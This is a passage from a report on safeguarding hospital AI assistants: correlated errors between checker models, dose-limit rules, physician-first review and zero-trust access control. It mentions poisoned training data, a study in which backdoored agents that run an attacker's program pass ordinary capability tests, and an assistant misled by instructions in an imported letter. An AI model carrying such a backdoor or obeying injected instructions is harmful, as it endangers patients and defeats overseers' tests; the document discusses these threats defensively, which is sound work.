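A second model can check every answer in seconds, but this helps only if the two models get different questions wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this by having models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

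For two models with the same error rate e, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is:

e + ρ(1 − e) = 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60

At this correlation, the second model would miss about 60% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 8% if their errors were unrelated.

Adding more models helps less than it would if their judgments were independent. Hossain and colleagues calculate that n judges with an average correlation of ρ are worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Their main group had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, so the group was worth about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were worth only 1.4.

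The errors of small open models were only weakly correlated with those of the leading models (0.07), but the small models were right only 66% of the time. A rough calculation suggests that a hospital using a small model to check a leading model's answers would catch about 55% of the mistakes, compared with 40% if it used another leading model. It would also get false alarms on about a third of the correct answers, compared with 3% or 4% with another leading model.

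Buying the second model from another company is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, but in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models from Google. Changing the type of checker may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two products built to make judgements and found that their errors correlated with those of language models.

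These experiments concern ordinary errors in judging text, not poisoned medical advice. Whether two models share a planted error depends on where the attacker planted it. False claims on the open web could reach both providers' training data, while an altered weights file would affect only one model. A falsified guideline would mislead both models if the hospital gave it to them.

Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples. A pharmacist could write dosing questions with known answers and count how often both models answer the same question wrong. But if the first model is wrong 8% of the time, 100 questions would produce only about eight errors to study, so the hospital would need several hundred questions.

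### Fixed rules

An ordering system can enforce dose limits without a language model by holding any order that exceeds the maximum set for the drug, the patient's weight and the patient's kidney function. This check always gives the same result for the same inputs, whereas GPT-4 gave varying answers to identical questions in a drug-interaction comparison described by Artsi and colleagues. Established databases in that comparison flagged 85 drug combinations that could disturb the heart's rhythm, while GPT-4 found eight, or 19 when the researchers asked specifically about that risk. The comparison used an old model, and because it treated the databases' findings as the standard, it couldn't show what the databases missed.

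A dose limit, like a pharmacist, catches large errors better than small ones. Poison in the model cannot change the limit, but the rule can still fail if the assistant supplies the inputs. If the assistant enters a normal kidney result for a patient whose kidneys are failing, the rule will approve the wrong dose. The ordering system should therefore read the result directly from the laboratory's records, and the assistant should not be able to edit the table of limits.

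### Reviewers who decide first

A physician who has already written down a dose may be less easily swayed by a wrong one from a model. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 physicians. One group saw the analysis of a customised GPT-4 before answering. The other answered first, using ordinary references, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers.

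Physicians who saw the model's analysis before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the analysis and revising their answers. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant. On final diagnoses and next steps, which lead directly to action, the group that saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

This result doesn't settle which order is safer. The model alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results, so following it more closely would tend to raise a physician's score. If an attacker had made its advice wrong, following it closely would have lowered scores, and the other order might have been better.

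Deciding first also protects only partially. Among the physicians who answered first, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the analysis but fell in 12. Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, and they still gave up many correct answers when the assistant was wrong.

The second opinion may not be independent either. In the group that answered first, physicians pasted their own assessment into the model along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case before considering the physician's assessment, but Everett and colleagues saw signs in the transcripts that it did not. A hospital could prevent this by generating the model's answer from the case alone and hiding it until the physician has recorded a dose.

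Recording the first answer also shows how often the advice changes a decision and in which direction. If an assistant kept persuading physicians to raise the dose of one drug, the pattern might be visible across the hospital even if each change looked reasonable.

| Check | How it could fail along with the model | How to keep it separate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | False papers enter both the graph and the training data | Have experts approve the graph's sources |
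| Source tracing | The reviewer opens the same altered document | Use the publisher's copy |
| Second model | Both models learned from the same text or received the same passages | Use another provider and a separate document store |
| Dose limit | The assistant supplies a wrong weight or kidney result | Read the values from the original records |
| Physician who decides first | The physician consults the same false guideline | Provide a reference that the assistant's suppliers cannot edit |

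### What zero trust means

Every one of these checks will miss some errors, so the hospital also needs to limit the harm a wrong answer can cause. Zero trust is a security approach for systems in which an attacker may already control some part. The standard description is NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020).

Organisations traditionally guarded the edge of their network and trusted whatever was inside. Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint can move freely around the boarding area. An attacker who gets into the network can move around it just as freely. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each thing worth protecting, such as a patient database.

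When a person or program requests access, a component called the policy engine decides whether to allow it. It can base this decision on who is asking, the state of their device, the time and their past behaviour. A second component, the enforcement point, opens or blocks the connection. Permission covers one session and one resource, so permission to read laboratory results does not let a program change prescriptions.

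NIST's publication covers networks, people and devices, and it predates today's AI assistants. The last column of the table therefore adapts its principles to these assistants and is not NIST's own advice.

| Principle | Basis in NIST's publication | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Treat model output as untrusted input | No device or program earns trust by its location or owner | Software reads a suggested dose as data, checks its format and range, and never runs the model's text as a command |
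| Grant least privilege | Each requester gets only the access that the task needs | The assistant can read the open patient's record but cannot edit guidelines or dose limits |
| Verify each consequential action | The system authorises a requester before granting access and can do so again during a session | The assistant drafts a medication change, and a clinician approves that exact drug, dose and patient |
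| Keep logs | The organisation collects data on requests and uses it to improve its rules | The log records the question, the retrieved passages, the model version, the proposed change and who approved it |
| Assume that a component is compromised | An attacker may already be inside the network | Staff can disconnect the assistant and continue working without it |

The last principle suits poisoned models because ordinary tests may not reveal the poisoning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, agents that would run an attacker's program passed the same capability tests as clean ones. A hospital could block that action without knowing about the backdoor by letting the assistant's server connect only to the patient records and the guideline store, so that it cannot download a program from anywhere else.

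Rose and colleagues warn that an attacker could trick a software agent into doing something the attacker has no right to do. An agent may also face weaker login checks than a person, such as a single stored key instead of a password and a second proof of identity. It would be safer for the assistant to borrow the limited rights of the physician using it than to have its own permanent account with access to every record. If the assistant then followed a malicious instruction in an imported letter, it could access only what that physician can.

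### Access is not truth

The most serious objection to zero trust is that it controls access but cannot establish whether an answer is true. Suppose a physician with a valid login asks about the right patient, and the assistant reads only the records it is allowed to read. It suggests ten times the correct dose, and the physician approves the order. The patient gets the wrong dose even though every request was authorised and every step was logged.

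NIST's description of zero trust supports this objection. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a valid account can still reach whatever that account is allowed to use. A poisoned assistant is in a similar position because the hospital permits it to give advice about doses. Industry guidance has the same limit. The review notice for Cloud Security Alliance's *Using Zero Trust to Secure Enterprise Information in LLM Environments* lists protecting sensitive information, allowing only authorised data to be shared, training users and monitoring, none of which would detect a false answer.

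The objection is right that zero trust does not make answers more accurate, but limiting access can still reduce the harm. In the earlier formula for harmful actions, zero trust leaves h, the share of harmful answers, unchanged, but it can raise c, the share of answers that somebody checks. If the software blocks every medication change until someone approves it, c becomes 1 for those changes. The share of errors caught, d, still depends on the reviewer and the checks described above, so approval without a good check would achieve little.

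Least privilege also limits how far an error can spread. An assistant that can update every medication list could harm hundreds of patients before anyone noticed, while one that can only draft changes to the open record exposes one patient at a time. If staff later discover the fault, they can use the log to identify which patients to contact.

This reply is much stronger for agents than for assistants that only answer questions. When a physician reads a dose on the screen and types it into the ordering system, the assistant has taken no action that a gate could block. The hospital can still have the ordering system check every order against the same limits, whether the dose came from the assistant, a textbook or the physician's memory.

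### Delay, cost and tired reviewers

Checks take time that staff may not have. In Everett and colleagues' trial, cases averaged 631 seconds when the model went first and 688 seconds when the physician did, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. An extra minute may be acceptable on a ward round but not during a resuscitation. Automated checks can also be slow. Artsi and colleagues say that models that reason at length or act as agents can take 5 to 10 seconds to respond, which they consider too slow for high-volume tasks.

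False alarms could be a bigger burden. Suppose a hospital's assistant produces 1,000 answers a day, one of them harmful, and a pharmacist spends three minutes on each flag. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the pharmacist would spend about two and a half hours a day reviewing about 50 flags, of which about one would be genuine. At the 56% rate implied by the knowledge-graph test, the reviews would take 28 hours a day. Someone who has dismissed 50 false alarms in a row may well dismiss a genuine flag too, so adding another check can lower the share of errors that reviewers catch.

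*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends layers of safeguards around high-risk content, which suggests a way to limit how much reviewers must check. Software could apply dose limits to every order, since this is fast and takes little computing power. A second model could check treatment advice, and a pharmacist could trace the advice to its source when the two models' answers differ or the drug is especially dangerous. Meeting summaries would need none of these checks. The hospital should still send a few randomly chosen unflagged answers to reviewers to find out what the automated checks miss.

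Zero trust also creates risks. Detailed logs contain private medical information and can be a target for attackers. The policy engine is a new point of failure. Rose and colleagues note that an outage could stop an entire organisation from working, and they recommend running copies of the engine in several places. A hospital would also need an emergency procedure that lets staff reach records and order drugs during an outage, with a review afterwards.

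The evidence for these measures is uneven. Alber and colleagues measured their checker's performance on test passages, and Everett and colleagues measured physicians' performance on written cases, but neither group measured harm to patients. NIST's publication is a design guide with no experiments, so it has no figure for how many harmful orders zero trust would prevent. A hospital could get its own figure by placing deliberately wrong orders, some obvious and some subtle, in a test copy of its system and counting how many get through.
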